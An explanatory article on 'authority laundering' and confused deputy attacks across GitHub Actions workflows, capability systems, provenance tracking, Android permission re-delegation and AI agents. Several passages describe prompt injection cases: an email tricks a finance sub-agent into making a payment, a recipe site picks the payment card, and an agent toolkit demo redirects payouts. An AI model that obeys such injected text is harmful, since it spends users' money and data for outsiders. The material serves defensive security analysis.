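# How untrusted requests gain authority as they pass through bots, build jobs and AI agents

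## Programs, permissions and the path from request to action

Authority laundering happens when an untrusted request gains authority as it passes through programs that act with their own permissions and do not pass along who made it. It appears wherever one program's output starts or steers another. This happens in the automated jobs that build and publish software and, more recently, among AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a mailbox or a code repository. Security researchers call the program in the middle a confused deputy, a program that unintentionally uses its own authority for a party that lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's story of a compiler that overwrote a file its user had no right to change.

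An invented example illustrates the problem. A software project keeps its code in a public repository (a store of files and their history) on the hosting service GitHub. A stranger files a public report, which GitHub calls an issue, complaining that the latest release is broken. A bot that scans new reports for certain phrases labels this one "release needed". The maintainers have set up a job that starts whenever that label appears. Although nobody at the project has read the report, the job builds the current code and publishes it as a new version, which users then install.

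The permissions in the example are real. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* ranks five roles, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and lists the actions each allows. It is also ordinary for a label to start a job. GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* uses as an example a job that starts when someone opens or labels an issue.

| Step | Who acts | Lowest role that lets a person do it by hand | Where the stranger still appears |
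|---|---|---|---|
| File the report | The stranger | Read | As the report's author |
| Apply the label | The bot | Triage | As the report's author, while the bot appears as the labeller |
| Start the job | GitHub, in response to the label | Write | In the data about the report, which the start condition ignores |
| Publish the package | The job | Write | Nowhere: the package registry receives a valid project credential |

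In this bare version, the stranger controls only the timing of a release. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a job triggered by a label runs from the last commit on the project's default branch, its main line of code, and the stranger cannot change that. If the job also copies text from the report into the build, the stranger gains some influence over the release's contents.

Authority laundering has four parts. First, the request has an untrusted origin, a party whose input triggered or shaped the action but who had no right to the result. Second, the request passes through at least one hop, where one program's output becomes another's input or trigger. Third, the origin is lost along the way. Fourth, the request ends with more authority than its author had. If any part is missing, the case changes. If a maintainer had filed the report, nobody would have gained authority.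 If the stranger had published the package directly, the fault would be a single wrong entry in a permission list. If the job had refused to run for outsiders' reports, the chain would have stopped there.

The origin is lost in the sense that no decision after the first one depends on the stranger's name. The name is still on the report for anyone to read, and a maintainer could reconstruct the chain afterwards by comparing times.

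Usage of the term varies. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies "authority laundering" to chains of delegation in which every step has permission but the combined result departs from what the user wanted. This can happen without an outsider, because an agent can split a user's own task into harmless-looking pieces. "Semantic laundering", a term that *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) credits to Romanchuk and Bondar, means that a poorly supported claim becomes acceptable once it has crossed an interface that agents trust. The claim can lead to a bad action later, but semantic laundering does not require any transfer of permission.

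### Permission and authority

A principal is a person, program or account to which an administrator assigns permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses vocabulary that is still standard. It defines an access control list as a list of the principals authorized to access some object. It also distinguishes authentication, which is verifying who is making a request, from authorization, which is granting a principal access. The bot in the example passes both tests because it is the project's bot and has permission to apply labels.

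Permission is narrower than authority. In a mailing-list exchange among Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Alan Karp gave the example of a user who has permission to invoke a service. If the service updates a database in response, the user has the authority to make that update, even if the user is not on the database's access list. Similarly, the stranger has permission to file a report and, through the bot and the job, authority to bring about a release.

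Anyone who audits the project by reading its role assignments will miss this. Murray and Lowe, in *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, made the general point that conventional safety analyses of access control track the permissions a subject can acquire but do not detect the effects it can cause indirectly. They instead treat authority as all the effects a subject can cause, and determine it by analysing causation in a formal model of the system. The model has to cover the programs' behaviour as well as their permissions, so this takes much more work than reading a table of roles.

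### Repositories, workflows and job tokens

Open-source projects take contributions from strangers, so their hosting services let people propose changes they do not have permission to make. The contributor makes a fork, which GitHub's *About forks* describes as a copy that the contributor owns and that stays connected to the original repository. The contributor edits the fork and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the edits into the original. Merging the pull request requires the Write role, and until someone with that role merges it, the project has not accepted the stranger's code.

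Continuous integration automatically builds and tests changes as they arrive, so maintainers can see whether a proposed change works before they spend time on it. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, and Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes how it works. When an event occurs in the repository, such as a push of new code or a pull request, GitHub finds the workflows that match it. A workflow is an automated job that the project defines in a file alongside its code. A machine called a runner then carries out the workflow's steps, which may include reusable components ("actions") written by other people.

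The job needs credentials for some of this work. GitHub creates a job token at the start of each job, a credential limited to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. Many workflows also use secrets, which are longer-lived credentials that the maintainers store in the repository's settings, such as a package registry password.

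When a project turns on GitHub Actions, GitHub installs an app, a program with its own identity and permissions on the repository. The job token belongs to this app, so a job that uses the token acts as the app, whether a maintainer or a stranger caused the event. Bots are often installed apps too.

GitHub blocks some chains of workflows. An event that a job causes with its job token normally doesn't start another workflow, so the labelling bot in the example would need its own app or a person's access token to start one. GitHub says the rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, and a job can still start another workflow through an explicit request, which GitHub calls a dispatch. Relying on the rule as a security boundary would be a mistake.

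How much a job can do for an outsider depends partly on the kind of event that triggers it. GitHub's usual trigger for pull requests withholds secrets and write permissions by default, but another, pull_request_target, supplies them. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organizations had at least one workflow exposed to dangerous triggers or to script injection, where an outsider's text becomes part of a command.

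### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An AI agent can pass a request along without following a rule that somebody wrote in advance. It receives a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan and calls tools, which are programs that search, send mail, edit files or make payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and hands parts of it to sub-agents.

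A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, through the same channel. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or other material that the model follows as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles the labelling bot. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message from an outsider contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The service can authenticate the caller but has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

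The email's author had permission to send a message and gained the authority to move money. In the build example, the bot could only apply a label, and a careful maintainer could have listed in advance everything the label would trigger. But an agent chooses among all its tools, and the outsider's text influences that choice. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself.

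### Stolen credentials and faulty programs

A real attack similar to the labelling bot example began in April 2026, when a two-day-old GitHub account commented on an old pull request in the repository of elementary-data, a Python package. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) recounts that the project had a workflow that started on new comments and placed their text in a script, so part of the comment ran as code. The workflow file set no limits on the job token, which therefore had write permission by default. The attacker's code used that token to create a commit and trigger the project's existing release workflow. A version of the package that stole credentials was on the public Python registry within ten minutes of the comment. StepSecurity, a security company that analysed the case, noted that the attacker never touched the project's main branch or opened a pull request.

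Authority laundering differs from password theft because the service correctly identifies the caller as the project's own job or the user's own agent. When a thief presents a stolen credential, the service misidentifies the thief as its owner. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several AI agents, lists manipulating an authorized agent and stealing a token as separate threats.

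Real attacks often combine a workflow that outsiders can trigger with stolen credentials. In early 2026, an attacker used such a workflow to get into the repository of an action for Trivy, a security scanner, and collected tokens there. Three weeks later, the same attacker used those tokens to redirect nearly all of the project's version tags, the names by which other projects fetch a given release, to malicious code. Promptly replacing every credential would have prevented the second attack, but unless the workflow was also fixed, it would have given the new credentials to the next outsider who exploited it.

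Laundering is harder to distinguish from a flaw in a single program. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* argues that in every incident it reviews, including elementary-data, a platform feature behaved exactly as documented. That is a fair description of the platform, but the workflow also had an error because it ran a comment as code, which StepSecurity calls a vulnerability. That error alone does not explain the release. If the job's token had been read-only, the attacker could still have run code on a temporary machine but would have had no obvious way to reach the registry from there. The flaw let the attacker run code, and the token and the release workflow supplied the authority to publish. The invented example has no coding error. The bot labels reports, the label starts the job and the job publishes, all as the maintainers intended.

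### Why every check can pass

Suppose the project's owner has a policy that only people with the Write role may bring about a release. The stranger files a report, which anyone may do. The bot applies a label, which its role allows. GitHub starts the job because the label matches the condition in the workflow file. The registry accepts the package because the job has a valid credential. Each decision is correct under its own rule, but the release breaks the policy because no step checks whether the person whose report led to it has the Write role.

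Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts this in a short piece of notation. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation *o* on a resource *r*. An event is a triple (*o*, *r*, ℓ), where the lineage ℓ is the chain of steps that led to it. A check that looks only at what the caller holds is a function *A* that gives the same answer for every lineage:

*A*(*o*, *r*, ℓ) = *A*(*o*, *r*, ℓ′) for all ℓ and ℓ′.

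Let *o* be "publish" and *r* the package. A release that follows a maintainer's request and one that follows the stranger's report have different lineages, but *A* must accept both or refuse both. Tightening the job's permissions enough to block the stranger's release therefore stops the job from publishing for anybody. This follows from the definition and is not evidence of how many deployed systems work this way, but it shows that the permission check in those systems lacks the release's lineage. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, attribute the same difficulty among AI agents to the gap between the agent that sends a request and the principal from whom the authority came.

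Plenty of useful automation lets outsiders cause things they could not do themselves. A project that runs its tests on every stranger's pull request does so on purpose, and nobody calls it an attack. A maintainer might argue, with some justification, that the project likewise authorized anyone to cause a release, because it gave the bot the right to label and wrote the rule that a label starts a release. Gallo's model can distinguish these cases because its privileges can cover the operations a principal is entitled to cause as well as those it performs directly. The stranger would then be entitled to cause a label or a test run, but not a release.

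GitHub's table of roles records only what each role may do. Maintainers usually have in mind what an outsider may cause to happen but have not written it down, so a program has no rule to check a request against. Ordinary logs don't settle the matter afterwards either. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* observes that in systems with several agents, logs may show that one service called another but cannot show that anyone authorized the delegation.

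## The confused deputy problem and its formal definition

### The compiler at Tymshare

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, whose name was built into the compiler. To let it write that file, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

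Tymshare also kept its billing file in SYSX. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler's licence covered SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and found none. The compiler could have refused file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused names in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before anyone had thought of that name, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever someone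 added another. The output code was correct until the staff granted the licence. To notice that the licence made the code wrong, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but the compiler could not specify which one to use when it asked to open a file. Meanwhile, the rules for opening files had grown to fourteen logical operators, and each clause that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure.

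To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the user's authority, its request for the billing file would fail, as it should. But some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalize the call, which also required changes in many parts of the system.

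### Names that carry permission

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The compiler would start with a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. It would write through these capabilities and never handle a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it, and so could not give one to the compiler. The programmers would not need to foresee the attack, because the user would choose a file and show the right to write to it in a single act. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. Hardy reported that the company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists.

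*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes two things that capabilities do. One is to remove ambient authority, which the paper defines as authority that a program exercises but does not select. It compares ambient authority to a world in which doors open by themselves for the right people, so nobody carries keys. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Making the program choose a key helps but isn't enough, because a compiler that tries every key it holds until the file opens will still open the billing file with its own key.

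Another approach is to make naming a resource always convey the authority to use it. Miller and colleagues concluded that in such a system, a malicious party cannot confuse a deputy by naming a resource that the party has no right to access. This conclusion covers only attacks in which the adversary names the target. Miller and colleagues also conceded that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

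### When a program is free of the attack

Judging how much the claim leaves open requires a definition of the attack that does not mention capabilities. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed to be the first such definition in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They built a small model language in which every item in memory has an owner. Principals are partially ordered by rank, so two principals may be incomparable. Code may write to an item only if it runs at or above the owner's rank. A program is a series of blocks, each running with one principal's authority. One block is an empty slot where the adversary may put any code. The deputy is another block, with a higher rank.

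A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, the adversary either cannot affect the item's final value or could have written that value directly. The second case is not a confused deputy attack because the adversary did not need the program's authority to write the value.

In symbols, let *F*(*c*, *r*) be the final value of item *r* when the whole program runs with adversary code *c* in the slot. Let *S*(*c*, *r*) be its final value when *c* runs alone, with only the adversary's authority. Both runs start from the same memory. The program is free of the attack if, for every protected item *r* and every *c* whose run finishes, at least one of these conditions holds:

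1. *F*(*c*′, *r*) = *F*(*c*, *r*) for every *c*′ whose run finishes.
2. *S*(*c*″, *r*) = *F*(*c*, *r*) for some *c*″.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions. Suppose the caller names the billing file as the output file and submits one source program, then does the same with another that compiles to different output. The billing file ends up with different contents in each case, so the first condition fails. The second fails because the caller could not have written those contents to the file directly.

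The definition concerns what ends up in memory, so it does not cover a deputy that reads out a secret. It also excludes runs that never finish, so a mechanism that halts the program at the moment of attack satisfies it, even if the adversary can then stop the service at will.

### Supplying the target, the value or the condition

Rajani and colleagues ran the model language under two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks the running block's rank when the block writes. The compiler outranks the billing file's owner, so the overwrite succeeds. Under capabilities, the system checks earlier, whenever a block obtains a reference that permits writing. The caller's block cannot obtain such a reference to the billing file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Capabilities therefore stop attacks by explicit designation, in which the adversary supplies the target.

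In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it. In the simplest case, the adversary may write to one item, and the deputy copies that item's value into a protected item. Whichever value the adversary writes, such as 41 or 42, ends up in the protected item. Both conditions fail, even though the adversary has passed no capability to the deputy. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, where text a visitor submits to a website alters a command the web server sends to its database.

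The adversary can have even less control than that. In another example, the deputy reads a true-or-false item that the adversary is allowed to write, and stores either 41 or 42 in a protected item depending on its value. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, so the adversary influences only which one is stored. The labelling bot in the previous section is the same kind of case, since the stranger's report influences only whether a release happens. Turning the job's publishing credential into a capability would not help, because the job is supposed to have it.

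Value attacks have a close parallel in software for building AI agents. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values the model supplies are authorized. In a demonstration on a simulated merchant account, LangChain's default path carried out a prepared call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The agent was allowed to use the payout tool, and only the account number in the call was unauthorized. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so products built on this software don't necessarily have this gap.

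Capabilities can rule out implicit designation too, but only under severe restrictions. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a protected item that the adversary may not write. Under this restriction, the deputy cannot write to any such item either. Hardy's compiler would break the restriction by holding a capability for its own statistics file. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Capability tokens for AI agents have a related limit. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores content and quantity cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is authorized and externally observable.

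### Endorsement

The definition so far is too strict for an ordinary business. Suppose the compiler charges by the size of the source program. A customer who submits a longer program changes the billing file, which the customer is not allowed to write to. Both conditions fail, although the owner wants the program's size to affect the bill.

Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark a block as endorsed, meaning that it deliberately acts on another party's behalf. The definition then applies only to unbroken runs of unmarked blocks. Their full compiler example has three blocks: the caller's code, the step that compiles the program and writes the output, and the step that writes the bill. If the programmer endorses the third, writing the bill no longer counts as an attack. The first two still form an unmarked run in which the caller can name the billing file as the output, so the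 program correctly fails the definition.

The definition relies entirely on the programmer to say what is endorsed. If the billing step contained an error that let customers set their own charge to zero, the program would still pass, because the definition doesn't cover what happens inside an endorsed block. It also can't settle the argument over whether the project with the labelling bot had authorized strangers to cause a release, because somebody at the project would have to say whether the release job was endorsed.

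### Tracking influence

Rajani and colleagues also replaced capabilities with provenance tracking, which records whose data went into each value. Their lighter version, explicit provenance, labels a value with the highest rank that is no higher than any owner whose items the program read to compute it. The reference that selects the target gets a label in the same way. Outside endorsed blocks, a write to item *r* goes ahead only if

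ℓₜ ⊓ ℓᵥ ≥ *O*(*r*),

where ℓₜ is the label on the target reference, ℓᵥ the label on the value, *O*(*r*) the owner of *r*, and ⊓ the highest rank at or below both. A low-ranked party's data can then neither fill a high-ranked item nor select it.

Explicit provenance stops the compiler attack and the copied-value attack. It also stops attacks in which the deputy follows a privileged reference that is already in memory the adversary may write. It does not stop the branch attack, because 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's code and carry the top label. The proof that explicit provenance prevents all attacks therefore needs restrictions, though slightly weaker ones than the proof for capabilities needs. The deputy's code still must not contain a reference to a protected item that the adversary cannot write, but the low-ranked part of memory may contain such references.

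Full provenance adds a label, *pc*, for the path the program has taken. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers *pc* to reflect whoever influenced the condition, and restores it afterward. A write must now satisfy ℓₜ ⊓ ℓᵥ ⊓ *pc* ≥ *O*(*r*). In the example with the true-or-false item, the adversary's influence on the condition lowers *pc*, so the system refuses the write. Rajani and colleagues proved that full provenance prevents every confused deputy attack in their language, apart from whatever the programmer has endorsed. It also adds much more runtime overhead than explicit tracking.

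| What the program does | Attack? | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a target the adversary names | Yes | Allows | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Copies the adversary's value into a protected item | Yes | Allows | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Follows a privileged reference already in low-ranked memory | Yes | Allows | Allows | Stops | Stops |
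| Chooses between two writes on the adversary's condition | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| Copies low-ranked data upwards, with no adversary code present | No | Allows | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Branches on low-ranked data, with no adversary code present | No | Allows | Allows | Allows | Stops |

The last two rows of the table are false alarms, because provenance rules depend on the rank of the data, whether or not an adversary has touched it. Full provenance enforces a stronger property, information flow integrity, under which low-ranked data may affect high-ranked items only through endorsement. Every program with this property is free of confused deputy attacks, but a program without it can also be free of them.

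Capabilities can also raise false alarms. Suppose a deputy always writes 1 to a protected item, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary's code merely computes a reference it has no right to use, the capability rules halt the whole program, including the deputy, whereas explicit provenance would let the program finish.

All these mechanisms assume a system that supervises both the deputy's code and the adversary's, which nobody can do on an open network. *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and uses checks that only honest parties carry out. Its example is a token exchange, a program that swaps one digital currency for another. A customer gives the exchange a payment function to call when it collects the customer's money. An attacker instead gives it the exchange's own payment function, so the exchange pays out when it should be collecting.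 Checking the function on arrival would mean relying on the attacker's description of it. Instead, when it calls the function, the exchange declares that the call comes from an untrusted context. The exchange's own payment function accepts only trusted calls, so the call fails.

Ren and colleagues define freedom from confused deputy attacks in terms of function calls. An attacker may reach only functions whose published label admits attackers, and a call from trusted code must be at least as trusted as the function's label requires. They proved that programs following their typing rules have this property even when attackers ignore the rules, and a version of the proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. Their intended settings include systems built on the Model Context Protocol. Because the definition covers calls and not final values, it is closest to explicit designation. The typing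 rules handle untrusted values separately and allow a programmer to endorse them.

### A definition for AI agents

For AI agents, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a much simpler test. They treat users, tools, files, web pages and the agent itself as sources, and collect permissions in a set *R*. A pair (*a*, *b*) is in *R* if *a* may access or influence *b*. When the agent accesses a target during a user's task, a confused deputy attack occurs if

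(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In their example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the user gains the agent's access.

The test needs no labels on data, and any service that knows both sets of permissions could apply it. But it leaves out the reason for the access. Hardy's compiler was given its licence only so that it could write its statistics file, yet the test, taken literally, flags that write because the user who ran the compiler could not write there.

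Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* avoids this by also requiring that the deputy acted as a consequence of the request and that the request designated the target. The statistics file then counts as the compiler's own housekeeping. The second requirement would exclude value and branch attacks, where the request designates nothing. Gallo's later paper, *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), treats a named target, a supplied value, an influenced branch and a stored reference all as causal paths from a request to an effect. Provenance tracking is one kind of evidence for these paths. The accompanying proof assumes that the record preserves every causal link between a request and a protected effect, which the implementation must ensure.

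### Text from a third party

Siu and colleagues' test compares the agent with its authenticated user. Suppose the user asks for a summary of customer emails, and one email contains an instruction to send all customer data to an outside address. If the user is allowed to send that data, (user, target) is in *R* and the test finds no confused deputy. It misses the authority gained by the email's author because the author does not appear in the formula.

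Other work, including *Delegation Without Trust*, uses the term for exactly this case. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), it was unclear in traditional cases which principal the deputy served, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the principal intended. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent decides probabilistically and that its decisions depend on its prompt.

Siu and colleagues do cover the malicious email, but separately, as indirect prompt injection, which requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. The instruction to send out the customer data meets both conditions. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first, so an agent asked to cook from the recipe may follow it.

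The difficulty comes when the outsider's text changes how the agent does its assigned task. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients, reads an instruction on a recipe site to use a particular payment card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. Their definition of injection requires an action that does not serve the task, so it does not cover this case.

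Their general formula for a secure action has the same problem. It requires that the action serve the task, and that either every source of instructions be authenticated *or* the action serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the check on sources has no effect. A further condition, on which sources may send data to which destinations, could still rule out the card if *R* barred the recipe site from influencing payments. But the site's ingredient list also determines what the user pays, so *R* would have to separate the two kinds of influence, and Siu and colleagues do not work out how.

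Rajani and colleagues' definition handles the third party more directly, because it has an adversary where the agent framework has a user. If the email's text is the slot and the customer data's destination is the protected item, the email is an attack, because different emails lead to different destinations and the email's author could not have sent the data alone. But the definition also classifies honest emails as attacks. If a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, every supplier's email affects a bank balance that the supplier cannot change directly. To allow these payments, the user would have to endorse the payment step, which would exempt fraudulent invoices too.

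Full provenance does not transfer easily to a language model either. In the model language, the system can track which items went into a value, but any text a language model has read might have influenced its output. A cautious tracker would give everything the agent produces the rank of the least trusted text the agent has read, and one outside email would then block every protected action for the rest of the task. To avoid this, the tracker would have to identify which inputs led to an action, which Siu and colleagues list as an open problem.

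Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* avoids attribution by limiting every action to what the user authorized for the task. An agent authorized only to summarize a document cannot validly delete files, even if the document contains instructions to do so. But an injected instruction still passes if it falls within the user's grant. If the user authorized payments without naming the payees, a payment to the attacker is valid. Gallo also notes that an agent under an adversary's influence might present an action caused by a request as its own initiative, in which case the user's limits would not apply.

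Siu and colleagues restrict their framework to one agent acting for one user. When that agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the framework does not specify how the user's permissions carry over, or whose permissions the second agent's actions should be compared with.

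## How permissions should shrink along a chain of programs

*Permission Re-Delegation*, a 2011 paper by Felt, Wang and colleagues, examines whose permissions should count when one Android app acts for another. It proposes that an app that receives a message should keep only the permissions it shares with the sender.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Android isolates apps from one another and gives each one its own permissions, but apps can still send each other messages. In 2011, users approved an app's permissions when they installed it. Felt and colleagues defined permission re-delegation as when an app that has a permission uses it to perform a task for an app that lacks it, without involving the user. This is a confused deputy problem in which the deputy's authority comes from the user's approval. The definition covers only resources that users control through permissions, such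 as the camera, location and contacts.

Developers can cause the problem by accidentally exposing an internal function, deliberately offering a function without foreseeing how another app will use it, or setting the wrong limits on what callers can do. They have little incentive to look for these mistakes, because the harm falls on the user, not their app. Felt and colleagues therefore wanted a defence that did not depend on developers' diligence.

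They first examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and a component that could run in the background and accepted messages from any app. They found 320 such apps (37%), including 11 of the 16 core apps. These apps were exposed but not necessarily vulnerable, since a message is harmless unless it can lead to a protected operation. The count also did not account for apps that check the sender's permissions when a message arrives, but only 1 of 50 randomly chosen apps with public components did so to protect a component that could run in the background.

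To find actual attacks, the researchers wrote a tool that traced paths through the core apps' code from public entry points to protected system functions. They then tested the paths and found 15 working vulnerabilities in 5 apps. Every attack ran in the background, unseen by the user. The tool could not follow some kinds of code, so it probably missed other vulnerabilities.

The Settings app was one of the five. When a user pressed its button for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking, the screen sent a message to another component of Settings, which turned the feature on or off. That component accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could send it to switch on location tracking. Android normally required the user's approval for an app to control any of these features. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

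### The intersection rule

Felt and colleagues called their defence IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the general term for messages between running programs. Let *P*ₜ(*X*) be the permissions of app *X* at time *t*. If a requester *R* sends a message to a deputy *D* at time *t*, then

*P*ₜ(*D*) = *P*ₜ₋₁(*D*) ∩ *P*ₜ₋₁(*R*).

The requester's own permissions stay the same. Every app starts with the permissions the user granted, and no rule adds to them while the app runs.

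Suppose a game sends a message to an organizer app, which then sends one to a messaging app.

| App | Granted by the user | Left when the app acts |
|---|---|---|
| Game | {internet, vibration} | {internet, vibration} |
| Organizer | {internet, contacts, location} | {internet} |
| Messaging app | {internet, contacts, text messages} | {internet} |

The organizer keeps only internet access, the one permission it shares with the game. The messaging app has only internet access in common with the reduced organizer, so it cannot send a text or read the contacts. The contacts are protected because the rule uses the sender's current permissions. If Android used the organizer's original permissions instead, the messaging app would keep its access to contacts, and the game could reach them through the two apps even though it could not reach them through the organizer alone.

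The same argument works for a chain of any length. Let *G*ᵢ be the permissions granted to the *i*-th app, starting from 0, and let *C*ᵢ be what it has left when it acts. Then *C*₀ = *G*₀, and for every later app *C*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ ∩ *C*ᵢ₋₁. An intersection is contained in both of its parts, so *C*ᵢ ⊆ *C*ᵢ₋₁ at every hop. It follows that

*C*ₙ = *G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ ⊆ *G*₀.

Each hop can remove permissions but not add them, so no app in the chain can use a permission that the first app lacked. An app that had already lost permissions because of an earlier message would have even fewer.

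IPC Inspection reduces the receiving app's permissions whatever the message contains, so it also covers requests that supply only a value or a condition. Capabilities let such requests through in the previous section's examples. But an app also loses permissions when a message has no effect on what it does next. The guarantee covers only permissions that users grant, so an app might still let a stranger change data in its own database.

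Felt and colleagues built the rule into a modified version of Android 2.2, where it blocked all the attacks they had found.

### Stack inspection and execution history

The idea of intersecting permissions came from software that runs trusted and untrusted code inside one program. While a program runs, the computer keeps a call stack, a list of the functions that have started but not yet finished. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes how Java searched this list, from the newest call to the oldest, before a dangerous operation. If Java found code that the local policy barred from the operation, it refused. Trusted code could end the search early by explicitly enabling a privilege, which meant taking responsibility for its callers. Otherwise, all the code on the stack needed permission for the operation.

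A function disappears from the stack when it finishes, even if its result is still in use. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) gives an example in which a trusted function asks an untrusted one for a file name, receives the name of a secret file, and displays that file. The untrusted function has already returned when the system checks the stack, so only trusted code remains and the system allows the display. The system would have refused if the untrusted function had tried to display the file itself.

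Java has since abandoned the mechanism. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021) proposed phasing out the Security Manager, the part of Java that relied on stack inspection. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) then proposed preventing developers from enabling it, and it is now permanently disabled, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. *JEP 486* cites rare use on servers and high maintenance costs as the reasons, not the problem with returned values.

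*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) addressed that problem by taking into account all the code that had run. In its history-based access control, each piece of code has a fixed set of rights that depends on where it came from. Whenever a piece of code runs, the program keeps only those of its current rights that are also in that set, and the rights stay reduced after the code returns. In the file-name example, because the untrusted function has no file access, the program would still lack it when the trusted function tried to display the file.

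A program that ever ran untrusted code would soon be unable to do much, so Abadi and Fournet provided two ways to restore rights. "Grant" gives trusted code some of its own rights back for one block of code. "Accept" lets trusted code run something less trusted, check the result and then recover rights it had before. The programmer is responsible for the checking in both cases. Felt and colleagues left such operations out of IPC Inspection because they feared that developers would restore permissions whenever they saw a missing-permission error.

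History-based control also refuses harmless actions. *Beyond Stack Inspection*, by Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, describes a trusted program that calls an untrusted component, which only prints a message that the program has started. The trusted program then tries to open a file whose name it chose, and the system refuses because untrusted code has run. If the programmer swaps the two steps, the program works, even though neither depends on the other.

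### Passing the list of callers along

Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues developed *Quire*, another defence for Android, at about the same time as IPC Inspection. Quire attaches a list of callers to each request. In their example, a malicious app without the location permission asks a mapping app for help, and the mapping app asks the phone's location service. The service receives a list naming both apps and refuses because the malicious app lacks the permission.

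Quire's list of callers is not signed. Android tells each app who its direct caller is, and an app cannot fake that, but the earlier names are ordinary text that an app in the middle could change. Adding a false name does not help the app, because each extra name can only reduce what the request may do. Quire, unlike IPC Inspection, deliberately lets an app remove its callers from the list so that it can offer others a safe, limited service. The app then acts on its own behalf with its own full permissions, so the request's authority can rise to that app's level.

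Quire uses cryptographic codes for separate statements that apps make. For example, a game can attach a code to a purchase order so that a payment app cannot alter the order before passing it on. Maintaining the list of callers takes little time. It added about 70 microseconds to a single call, a 21% slowdown for a call that did nothing else, and about a millisecond to a chain of ten apps.

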